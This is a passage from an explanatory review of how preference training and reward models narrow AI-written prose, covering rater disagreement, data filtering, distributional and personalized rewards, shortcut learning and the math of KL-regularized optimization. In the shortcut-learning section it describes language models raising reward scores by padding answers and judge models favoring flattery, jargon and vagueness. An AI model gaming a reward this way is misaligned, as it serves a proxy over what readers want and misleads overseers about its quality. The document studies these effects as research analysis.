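The three-style example matters only if real raters are divided in a similar way. Datasets usually have too few judgments of each text to show whether they are. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments per item, which gives a better picture. Their raters scored 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests on a scale of 1 to 5, producing 18,750 scores. The raters also compared 10 pairs of answers to each request and marked their preferences as strong or weak, which added 12,500 comparisons.

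The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all raters give the same response and highest when their responses are spread evenly. Entropy was mostly towards the high end, and for some pairs raters were spread almost evenly across the options, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Because the study selected requests with many good answers, raters probably disagreed more than they would on ordinary requests. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticisms concern the similarity of models' answers and don't affect these ratings.

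Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, a different team from the one that measured typicality bias, looked at requests that came mainly from real users. They studied two datasets:

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs on which raters preferred different answers | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
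| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The 39% and 24% leave out pairs where all the raters saw a tie or had only a slight preference, so the disagreements they count aren't trivial. To find the causes, the researchers read samples of these pairs and listed every likely reason for each. Length came up most often, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Format came up in 20% and 32%, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. One example of aesthetic taste was a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", where raters split between two nonsense poems.

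Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not mistakes. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because they inferred the reasons themselves, and when three of them labeled the same pairs, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They also listed errors in the answers as a cause in 14% and 24% of the samples.

Studies of particular kinds of writing also find a mixture of shared and individual taste. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had revised. The average clarity rating was −0.44 on a scale from −2 (prefer the model's version) to 2 (prefer the original). But raters preferred the original for a substantial portion of the texts, and some raters clearly favored the originals overall. A reward model trained on the average would learn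 to score the language model's versions higher.

In *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, Belfi, Vessel and Starr (2017) found that online readers of haiku and sonnets disagreed widely about which poems were most appealing, but generally agreed about whether a poem's emotional tone was positive or negative. Vivid imagery was the best predictor of appeal across readers. So readers can share a reason for liking poems without liking the same ones, perhaps because they differ in which images they find vivid.

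There is also evidence that readers agree. The critic I. A. Richards had about 100 literature students write down their impressions of 13 poems, and concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* describes a later statistical reanalysis and two follow-up studies, which found significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales and very high agreement on liking. Richards had used poems that critics considered to differ in quality, so this agreement fits the earlier finding that raters agree when one piece is clearly worse.

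### Separating taste from noise

Psychologists have a method for measuring how much of a rater's verdict other raters share. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people judged the same artworks and faces in two sessions, and the researchers split the variation in the ratings into parts. Shared taste is the part that comes from some works being more popular with everyone. Private taste is the part that comes from a person liking a particular work more than others do in both sessions. A preference that disappears in the second session was probably noise.

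*Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that studies commonly find individual taste explains at least half of the variance in aesthetic judgments. For singing and speaking voices, *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* attributes 59% to 75% of the stable variance to private taste. The average correlation between a person's first and second ratings in that study was only 0.49, so much of the raw disagreement was inconsistency. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for prose, but preference datasets also need repeated ratings, because if each rater judges each pair only once, the data can't separate differences in taste from inconsistency.

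The amount of disagreement also depends on who the raters are. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), two groups rated the same artworks, but modeling individual differences helped only a quarter to a third as much in one group as in the other. Having fewer raters or ratings didn't explain the gap. One of these groups rated things in three domains. People who followed the consensus closely in one domain tended to do so in the others (correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4), but those who reversed a shared preference in one domain were no more likely to do so in another. If writing is similar, a rater who hates clichés in short stories may not mind them in emails.

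### Discarding the disagreement before training

Many developers remove disagreement from the data before training the reward model on it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments for each of more than 40,000 pairs of answers, on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three judgments that agreed most with each other and averaged them. If even those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the pair, because the task might be "overly subjective" or raters might have missed something.

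Agreement in the final dataset is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but the researchers measured it after this filtering and list the filter as one cause. Its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, used similar filters and reached 0.878. Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 in the HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores with the disagreements left in, but those are a different kind of rating, so we can't attribute the whole gap to filtering.

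Filtering makes sense when the disagreement comes from carelessness. Wang and colleagues' data includes programming and science questions, where an outlier is often wrong. For a story, though, the filter may discard a rater's judgment because it reflects a less common taste. Quality control could also affect how raters behave. If workers believe they'll lose the job for disagreeing with others too often, they have a reason to choose what they expect most people to like, which is probably familiar prose.

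Taking a majority vote has a milder effect in the same direction. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer familiar to spare prose and that three random raters vote on each pair. Familiar prose wins 65% of these votes, or 68% with five raters. A reward model trained on the majority labels of three raters would put familiar prose ahead by 0.61 points, about 50% more than the 0.41 it would learn from the individual choices.

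### What reward models do when raters split

If real reward models followed the Borda theorem, they would score two texts about equally when raters split evenly between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and trying them on 500 new examples from each. One HelpSteer2 model was trained to predict the combined helpfulness scores. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when raters had significant preferences for opposite answers.

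Some of this is random error. The researchers measured each gap in the direction that the model favored, so a noisy model shows a gap even for two equally good answers. The average gap was 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. It was much larger on the divisive pairs, so the model was favoring one side of the raters' disagreement.

Majority voting isn't the whole explanation. A Bradley-Terry model trained on every rater's individual choice made less confident predictions, but it still couldn't tell divisive pairs from pairs on which raters agreed. On MultiPref, its AUROC for this task (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.438, compared with 0.458 for a model trained on majority labels. A judge model also failed to distinguish the pairs on MultiPref, picking a winner in 73.8% of the divisive pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in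 divisive pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%).

This is evidence against a pure version of the faithful-average explanation. The reward often favored one response more strongly than the raters did, so preference training would push towards one side of a real disagreement. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't check which side the reward models scored higher when raters disagreed about aesthetic taste, so we don't know whether it was usually the more familiar one.

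Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared the average human rating with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judge models. The scores tracked the human average less closely when raters disagreed and when the answers were of similar quality. They suggest this is because developers mostly train such models on clear-cut examples.

But the correlations would have dropped somewhat even for a perfect model. If all the answers in a set have similar average ratings, there is less real variation to predict and random error matters more. An average of 25 ratings is also less precise when the ratings are widely spread. Comparing the models' predictions with how well one half of the raters predicts the other half on the same items would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

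### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each text a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, the model predicts the mean and variance of each text's scores. It then calculates the probability that text A beats text B as the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's. A text that some raters love and others hate should get a wide distribution.

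The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from hidden context, and found 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they mixed the two. So the method detected the conflict without any information that there were two groups.

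Zhang and colleagues tested their own version on the general datasets, but not on prose. It predicted raters' choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref) and was better at spotting divisive pairs, though still far from reliable, with an AUROC of 0.615. Their version also learned from how strongly raters preferred an answer. Without that information, a spread of scores can't separate the divided crowd in the three-style example from the crowd with one mild taste, because both produce the same choices.

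Developers still have to decide how to score a text that divides raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by their score near the bottom of the range, so an answer did badly if some raters might strongly object to it. On prompts designed to trick the model, this cut the rate at which the reward model preferred harmful answers from 25% to 13%, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. This caution makes sense for safety, but it would make prose more uniform, since it would penalize any style that some readers hate and favor the one that nobody minds. Ranking by the top of the range would favor styles that some readers love, but it would also reward bad writing that a few raters happened to like.

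### A reward for each rater or group

Another option is to keep track of who made each choice, as Marco and colleagues did for fiction. They combined five datasets covering 1,471 stories and film synopses and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was to a language model. They then trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader had rated higher.

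When Marco and colleagues grouped the readers by which measurements mattered most to each model, two clusters emerged, one mostly of lay readers and one mostly of experts. Predictability had about the same importance in both clusters, although importance doesn't show whether readers liked or disliked predictable texts. They interpret the clusters as two kinds of taste, but the clusters could also partly reflect what people were reading. Most of the lay readers came from two of the datasets and most of the experts from two others, each with its own stories and rating scales. The fifth dataset used literature students, who were spread across both clusters, and doesn't settle the question.

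The main drawback of such models is that they have little data for each person. Marco and colleagues note that many readers had rated only a few texts. In the dataset with literature students, each of the 65 stories had two raters, so the ten students rated an average of 13 stories each. Thirteen stories make at most 78 pairs, and these pairs aren't independent. That is very little data for learning the effects of 17 measurements, and a reward model for chat assistants has to cover many more kinds of text.

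One way around this is to train a single reward model on everyone's choices, with a label for the rater as an extra input. The model can learn what raters have in common from all the data and needs each person's choices only to learn how that person differs. But developers can do this only if they keep the labels. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contained only combined judgments, so Zhang and colleagues needed the help of the datasets' creators to publish the individual ones.

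Models for groups need less data per person, but they treat everyone in a group the same. A reader with unusual taste has to join whichever group is closest. Each group could also end up with its own uniform style and rarely see any other. That would reduce sameness across users but not the repetition each user sees.

Developers would also have to decide how the groups' rewards combine. A max-min reward trains the model to do as well as possible for the group that likes its output least. *MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 method for preference training, takes this approach to protect minorities from the majority. This might look like a remedy for homogenized prose, but in the three-style example it does nothing of the kind:

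| How the developer chooses | If a second choice is worth 5 out of 10 | If a second choice is worth 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (Borda count) | Familiar (average liking 6.0) | Familiar (3.6) |
| Highest average liking | Familiar (6.0) | Spare or ornate (4.2) |
| Max-min, with one style for everyone | Familiar (6.0) | Familiar (3.6) |
| Each rater's own favorite | All three (10) | All three (10) |

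Raters who love spare prose get nothing from ornate prose, and vice versa. Familiar prose is the only style that gives every group something, so the max-min rule picks it even when it has the lowest average score. If the model can vary its style and a second choice is worth 2 points, an even mix of the three styles gives every rater an average of 4, while familiar prose gives most raters only 2. The max-min rule would then choose the mix.

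### Personal rewards

The last row of the table supports personalized rewards, which try to give each reader what that reader likes. Varying the style without matching it to readers can be worse than always using one style. Suppose a model wrote in each style as often as raters put it first (40% spare, 40% ornate and 20% familiar) but assigned the styles at random. If a second choice is worth 5 points, raters would give its texts 4.8 out of 10 on average, less than the 6.0 they would give a model that always wrote familiar prose.

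There is still little evidence that personalized rewards work for writing. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalized, distributional and similar reward models relied on simulated disagreements, in which researchers decided what the imaginary users wanted and how common each taste was. Such tests can show that a method recovers tastes researchers put into the data, but not that real readers' tastes are as stable or as easy to learn.

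*PREFINE* (2025) tested a system for writing personalized stories on real people, and its study shows how hard personalization is to evaluate. Participants rated and commented on synopses, and the system used this history to write stories for each of them. The participants then scored stories from several methods out of 10. Because each person received different stories, the researchers couldn't calculate the usual measures of agreement between raters and could only compare the methods within each person's scores. If a participant gives a story 8, nobody else has scored the same story, so it's unclear whether the system matched that person's taste or wrote something that most people would like.

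## What reward models learn that raters did not mean

A reward model can go wrong even if every rater has the same taste, because its training data records which texts they chose but not why. It infers what they liked from what the chosen texts have in common, and some of those features may just have come along with the ones the raters wanted.

### How a shortcut gets into the reward

Suppose raters always choose the more thorough of two answers, and the more thorough answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that scored answers only by word count would predict 80% of their choices. Real reward models can do better, but length is much easier to detect than thoroughness, so they're likely to reward length to some extent too. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

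A reward model that treats length as a sign of thoroughness causes little trouble on the original pairs, where the two usually go together. But once a language model trains on the reward, it can raise its score by padding its answers. Even if the raters have excellent taste and never chose an answer for its length, the reward is still a flawed proxy for what they like. More of their choices would help only if enough of the new pairs compared a long, empty answer with a short, thorough one. Lists, bold text and stock phrases can become shortcuts in the same way.

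Length is the best-known case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that the answers raters choose tend to be longer than the ones they reject, and that RLHF greatly amplifies this tendency. Answers also grew longer in another system it cites, which scored them against checklists. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them. So length can grow even when no rater has asked for it. Correcting a shortcut such as length may not be enough, because reward models rely on several, and training can shift to exploiting the others.

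It's less clear how much of the lean towards length is a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), some reward models strongly favored long answers and others strongly favored short ones. Raters' taste is unlikely to explain both preferences, unless the models learned from very different raters.

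### Changing one feature at a time

To check whether a reward model shares people's taste or has learned a shortcut, researchers can change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same, and ask both people and the model which version is better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to contain more of it, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions had the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three judge models.

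Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but this varied a lot by feature. The reward models disagreed with people about 15% of the time on lists and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, where they favored the jargon-filled and vague versions much more often than people did. People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often, but the judge models chose them 75% to 85% of the time.

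The models leaned much further towards jargon and vagueness than people did, which is better evidence of error than these disagreement rates. If people are evenly split on a pair, the majority of three is close to a coin toss, and even a perfect reward model would disagree with it about half the time. So a rate above 50% doesn't prove that a model has learned the opposite of what people like.

The models also chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The gap between these figures may not mean that the models exaggerate the raters' preference, because a reward model that had learned this preference perfectly would score the list higher in every pair where nothing else differed. To show exaggeration, we'd need to know how far apart the scores were, not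 just how often the list won.

Jargon looks much more like a shortcut. In the same sample, when only one answer had jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers added jargon and changed little else, people favored the version with jargon far less than the models did. Perhaps the answers with jargon in the training data were often better informed, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. Averaged over the five features, adding a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. But the people who judged these pairs weren't the ones who rated the training data, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

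A reward model can also prefer polished prose before it learns from a developer's own raters. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compares a small reward model before and after training on 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the reward score. Eloquence added 1.40 points before this training and 0.81 afterwards. So the model had learned to prefer eloquence from earlier datasets, and the new raters' choices weakened that preference.

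After training, this reward model still gave the higher score to the rejected text in 26% of pairs. Some of that is probably noise in the choices, since GPT-4 Turbo couldn't separate the two texts on helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Tone also mattered. The researchers had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs while preserving the meaning. When the rewrite made the chosen text sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to favoring the rejected text rose by about 13%, a small but statistically significant effect.

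### Creative writing with the mistakes removed

Most of this evidence comes from assistant answers, where a reward model can do well by spotting errors. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs in which both texts are competent. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) across eight genres, including fiction, poetry and scripts. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers discarded texts with serious errors of grammar or fact and screened out pairs with large differences in length.

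Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative enough to publish, and a 2 meant competent but predictable. The test for a reward model was to give the higher score to the text the annotators preferred, and random guessing would be right half the time.

| Kind of model | Number tested | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest score in either language |
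|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output a single score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% and 81.8% |
| General language models used as judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |

The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues highlight for reward models that reason first is one model's score on the English pairs. The 64.6% in the table is the average of all three models over both languages. Writing out reasoning can't fully explain why these models lead, because general-purpose judges with extra reasoning ability did no better than the other general-purpose judges.

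Some of the numbers look unreliable. Two of the single-score models, from different developers, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Chinese poetry probably had only about 11 pairs, since nearly all its scores are multiples of one eleventh, yet the researchers emphasize how much accuracy varies by genre, including one model's 18.2% in that genre.

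The texts are also only loosely matched on length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A reward model that just favored longer text would probably have beaten chance. The single-score models barely beat chance, so they can't have been relying on length alone.

It's hard to say how well a perfect model could have done. The researchers accepted a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. They don't report an agreement coefficient, so we don't know how often the third annotator dissented or how well one annotator's choices predicted another's. Only four people judged the English texts.

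A bigger problem is that the benchmark can't show whether reward models misrepresent ordinary raters' taste. Its annotators followed scoring guidelines that reward originality and penalize predictable writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues' lay readers slightly preferred AI prose that trained readers rejected, so a reward model that had learned lay taste perfectly might also do badly on this benchmark. The 52.7% is good evidence that these reward models would be poor judges of creative quality by trained annotators' standards, but it fits both the Goodhart and faithful-average explanations. Lay raters would have to judge the same pairs to separate the two.

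### The case of "rather than"

The best evidence on a stock construction comes from research papers in natural language processing (NLP). In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted forms of antithesis, which sets a claim against a rejected alternative. "Rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in 1,821 papers from 2026. When GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, their first drafts used it 1.6 to 2.2 times per 1,000 words.

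Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses without knowing which year each came from. One found 11.5% of the randomly sampled 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3%, and both found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying (kappa of 0.18). The annoying uses tended to be more disparaging of the rejected alternative.

To test whether raters might have caused the increase, Zamaraeva and colleagues compared chosen and rejected answers in four preference datasets. The table converts their odds ratios into the chance that an answer with the construction beats an equally long answer without it. Numbers above 50% mean the construction is associated with being chosen.

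| Construction | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 judged) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o judged) | HelpSteer2 (people judged) | HelpSteer3 (people judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 50% | 52% | 58% | 55% |
| "not only X but Y" | 58% | 53% | 59% | 53% |
| "X, not Y" | 55% | 47% | 53% | 57% |
| "not X but Y" | 48% | 45% | 51% | 56% |
| "instead of" | 48% | 47% | 55% | 57% |

Chosen answers contain more uses of "rather than" in three of the four datasets, and the lean is strongest in HelpSteer2, at 58 to 42. People also favored the phrase more than the judge models did. This counts against the idea that the habit comes only from models grading other models. However, the comparison controls only for length, so raters may have preferred these answers for being more careful or precise in other ways.

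The researchers scored matched sentences with four open reward models from one family. They took 424 sentences with a "rather than" clause from papers and made two versions of each, one without the clause and one with a clause of the same length that made no contrast. The reward models scored the original above the shortened version in 76% to 89% of cases. More than half of the average gain came from the extra text alone, since the replacement clause raised the score by that much too. But the original still scored above the replacement in about 70% of cases. Because each sentence had only one replacement, the remaining difference could come from the contrast or from what the clause said.

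Three of the four reward models scored the clause higher in sentences that annoyed one of the two readers, but the other reader's judgments showed no such pattern. Nobody has asked a group of raters to judge the matched sentences, so we don't know whether the reward models are reflecting a human preference or adding one that raters don't have.

Evidence from training is also mixed. Zamaraeva and colleagues had the open model Tülu 3 8B write papers after each stage of its training, and "rather than" was no more common at the end than after SFT. With titles and abstracts from 2026, it appeared 0.44 times per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 in the final version. Only 11 to 13 papers at each stage used the phrase, so these rates are imprecise. Tülu 3's preference data favored the phrase only slightly, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect where raters like it more or training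 optimizes more strongly for their preferences.

Companies may also encourage constructions like "not X but Y" by asking for honesty. In UltraFeedback, models answered requests under randomly assigned instructions. Compared with telling models to be helpful, telling them to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Naming a stronger claim and then declining it is an easy way to sound careful. However, these models were from 2023, and telling a model to be honest isn't the same as training it to be.

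### Do judge models reward predictable stories?

Human raters somewhat prefer typical text, and developers often use judge models in their place. If preference training strengthens judge models' preference for predictable writing, they would push writing further towards sameness. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers release a version after each stage of training. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, yielding 1,389 usable stories.

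The researchers measured predictability by calculating the average surprise per token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) under the other family's base model. Compared with stories from its own base model, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising after SFT, and 7.0% and 7.7% less surprising at the two later stages. Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising after SFT and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. Nearly all of the fall therefore came during SFT, before any preference training.

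The result was different for a measure of how much more familiar each story was to its own family's fully trained model than to that family's base model. This relative familiarity kept rising through DPO for all ten prompts in both families. Preference training may have moved each family further into its own style without making its stories more predictable in general. The final stories have an advantage because the model that wrote them also scored them, but OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories show the same trend without that advantage.

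Each version then acted as a judge of 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded the probability p that the judge gave to choosing story x over story y. They fitted

p = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y).

A negative slope b means that the judge favors the more predictable story. When the judges were asked which story was better, b went from −0.057 for OLMo-2's base model to −0.069 for its final version. A slope of that size corresponds to two or three percentage points on an average pair. For Zephyr, b rose from +0.024 to +0.076. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten prompts, so the researchers calculated the largest shift towards predictable stories that would be consistent with the data. It was 2.7 percentage points on an average pair and about 5 on the widest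 pairs.

After training, the judges also chose the longer story more often when asked which was "more creative". On the same question, both base models chose a story over the same words in random order, but every trained version failed this check. Most trained versions tended to answer "A" whichever text was in that position, and Zephyr's SFT version picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. All the judges passed when asked which text was "better". A developer who asks a small judge model which text is more creative may therefore get confident answers that have little to do with creativity.

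The main weakness of the design is that every pair set a story from one stage of training against a story from another. Later stories are also more predictable, so the data can't separate a preference for predictable text from a preference for the work of better-trained models. The researchers tried to fix this by having Zephyr's final version write stories of similar quality that differed only in predictability:

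- Asking for an improbable story didn't make the stories less predictable.
- Making the word choices more random did, but some stories stopped making sense.
- Picking out the least predictable of its ordinary stories also turned up incoherent ones.

The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which and thought the more predictable one was better in six. A judge model that favored predictable stories here might have been right.

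Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work from 2024 in which judge models gave higher scores than people did to text the judges could easily predict. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 stories by people with 100 by five language models, without telling the human raters or the judge model who wrote what. People rated the two sets about equally creative (3.16 out of 5 for the human stories, 3.27 for the AI stories). The judge model gave every AI story a 5 for creativity and scored the AI stories higher than the human ones on all 11 qualities in the study, including novelty (4.90 against 4.20).

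The judge model gave higher scores on all 11 qualities, even novelty and surprise, to stories it could predict more easily. The human ratings showed the same tendency on nearly all the qualities, but weakly, with correlations no stronger than −0.23. Part of the judge's pattern could come from something else, such as polish, because AI stories are more predictable than human stories and also differ from them in many other ways.

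These findings are compatible with Nik Khah and Bahreini's. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much training changes a judge, while Tutone and colleagues measured a finished judge. OLMo-2's base model already leaned towards predictable stories before any training as an assistant, so the preference may come mostly from learning to predict text. The two studies also used different models, and small open models may not represent the judges that companies use. Either way, the judge model preferred AI stories much more strongly than the human raters did. A developer who replaces people with such a judge would introduce an error that the people didn't make.

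### Which tics did raters choose?

The matched pairs allow a rough sorting of the habits that people complain about:

| Feature | What people do | What reward or judge models do | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Usually choose them | Mostly agree with people | Raters |
| Length | Favor longer answers, perhaps for the detail | Often favor padded answers too | Both |
| Jargon and vagueness | Show little liking for either | Choose them much more often | Model error |
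| Flattery | Choose it about half the time | Reward models match that rate, but judge models greatly exceed it | Judge-model error |
| "Rather than" | Choose answers with it slightly more often | Reward models score it higher even at equal length | Raters, with the size unexplained |
| Predictable stories | Favor them weakly | Some judge models favor them strongly | Raters, plus judge-model error |

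Raters seem to have chosen answers with lists, so collecting better data from the same people won't remove the lists. Jargon and vagueness fit the Goodhart explanation much better, because people who see the same answer with and without them don't share the models' preference for them. OpenAI's goblins also fit that explanation.

The source of "rather than" is the hardest to identify. A 58 to 42 preference is too weak to explain by itself why GPT-6 Sol uses the phrase in every paper it writes. Either training exaggerated a small preference or the phrase came from somewhere else, such as the example answers used in SFT. Testing Zamaraeva and colleagues' 424 matched sentences on ordinary raters would at least show whether the reward models overstate how much people like the phrase.

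## How training narrows prose apart from any error in the reward

Even if the reward model has learned exactly what raters like, the last step of RLHF can turn a mild preference into something close to a rule. A 58 to 42 preference for "rather than" could therefore be enough to explain how often GPT-6 Sol uses the phrase.

### Deriving the optimum

Optimization looks for the model with the highest average reward minus β times the KL penalty. To see what that model writes, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from text B to text A. The average reward changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and the penalty changes in proportion to

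β × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))].

Here π is the trained model's probability of writing a text and π_ref is the reference model's. The move pays off as long as the gain in reward exceeds the extra penalty, so at the optimum the two are equal for every pair of texts. Rearranging gives

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, gives the equivalent formula for a single text y, whose probability is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

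To bring in the raters, suppose that a share p of them prefers A to B and that the reward model fits their choices perfectly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, r(A) − r(B) is then log(p / (1 − p)), so

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that in the best model for either RLHF or DPO, a text's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times its preference share raised to the power 1/β. The paper reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer text A to text B and the reference model writes both equally often, then at β = 0.1 the 4 to 1 preference becomes 4^10 to 1, and the trained model writes A about a million times as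 often as B.

Smaller majorities also grow quickly:

| Raters who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Share of A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

The 58 to 42 preference for "rather than" would become 96 to 4 at β = 0.1.

Slocum and colleagues apply this to word choice, arguing that the optimal model would nearly always pick the same one of two synonyms even if people have no strong preference between them. This doesn't hold for an exact tie, because 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the reference model's proportions don't change. But in the table, a 55 to 45 preference is enough to give the popular word 88% of the output.

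These small preferences also accumulate within a passage. Suppose a passage has ten places where raters prefer one option 55 to 45, and the rewards for each choice add up. Writers who chose in the same proportions as the raters would take the popular option all ten times in about 0.25% of passages, while the trained model would do so in 28%.

### The three styles again

Most raters in the three-style example put familiar prose second, but it beat both spare and ornate prose by 60 to 40. A perfectly fitted reward model therefore scores it 0.41 and the other two styles 0. If the reference model uses each style a third of the time, the optimum is:

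| Style | Raters who put it first | Output at β = 1 | Output at β = 0.5 | Output at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20% | 43% | 53% | 96.6% |
| Spare | 40% | 29% | 24% | 1.7% |
| Ornate | 40% | 29% | 24% | 1.7% |

When β is low, the KL penalty is too small to prevent this narrowing. If the model wrote only familiar prose, its average reward would rise by 0.27, from 0.14 to 0.41. The KL divergence would be log 3, or about 1.10, so the penalty would exceed that gain at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1, where it would be only 0.11.

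Even if the reference model used familiar prose only 10% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would raise that to 86%. If the reward model had been trained on majority votes of three raters, the gap in scores would have widened to 0.61, and training an evenly mixed reference model would produce familiar prose 99.6% of the time.

The reward matches the raters' choices, so this is not a Goodhart failure in the strict sense. Fresh raters from the same pool would prefer the trained model's passage to the reference model's about 56% of the time. But it's hard to call the output a faithful average of their taste when a style that wins 60% of comparisons fills nearly all of it. The raters' average taste explains which style becomes dominant, and β determines how much of the output that style fills.

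*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that the bias persists even with an "oracle" reward model, one that fully represents human preferences. The bias would therefore remain even if developers fixed the problems that earlier researchers had often blamed, such as the limits of using a single reward for many people or a reward model overfitted to too little data.

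### Why real training may miss the optimum

Real models probably don't reach this optimum exactly. The derivation assumes that the network can give any text any probability and that training continues until the objective can't improve. Developers may stop earlier, which leaves the model somewhere between the reference model and the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to stop early, but argue that this can't remove the bias entirely because the training target is still biased.

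DPO can overshoot or undershoot its target. Raheja and Pochhi explain that its KL penalty holds only at the optimum, so nothing actively keeps the model close to the reference model before it gets there. DPO also tends to overfit when preferences look unanimous, as they do when a dataset records only one choice per pair. With a preference probability of 100%, the formula gives the rejected text no probability. DPO can undershoot because it learns from a fixed set of pairs, which gives it no signal about good texts they don't cover.

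The Tülu 3 results on "rather than" suggest that training can fall well short of its predicted effect. At β = 0.1, the slight preference for the phrase in that model's data should have roughly doubled the odds of using it, but DPO didn't make it more common. This is weak evidence, though, because very few papers used the phrase.

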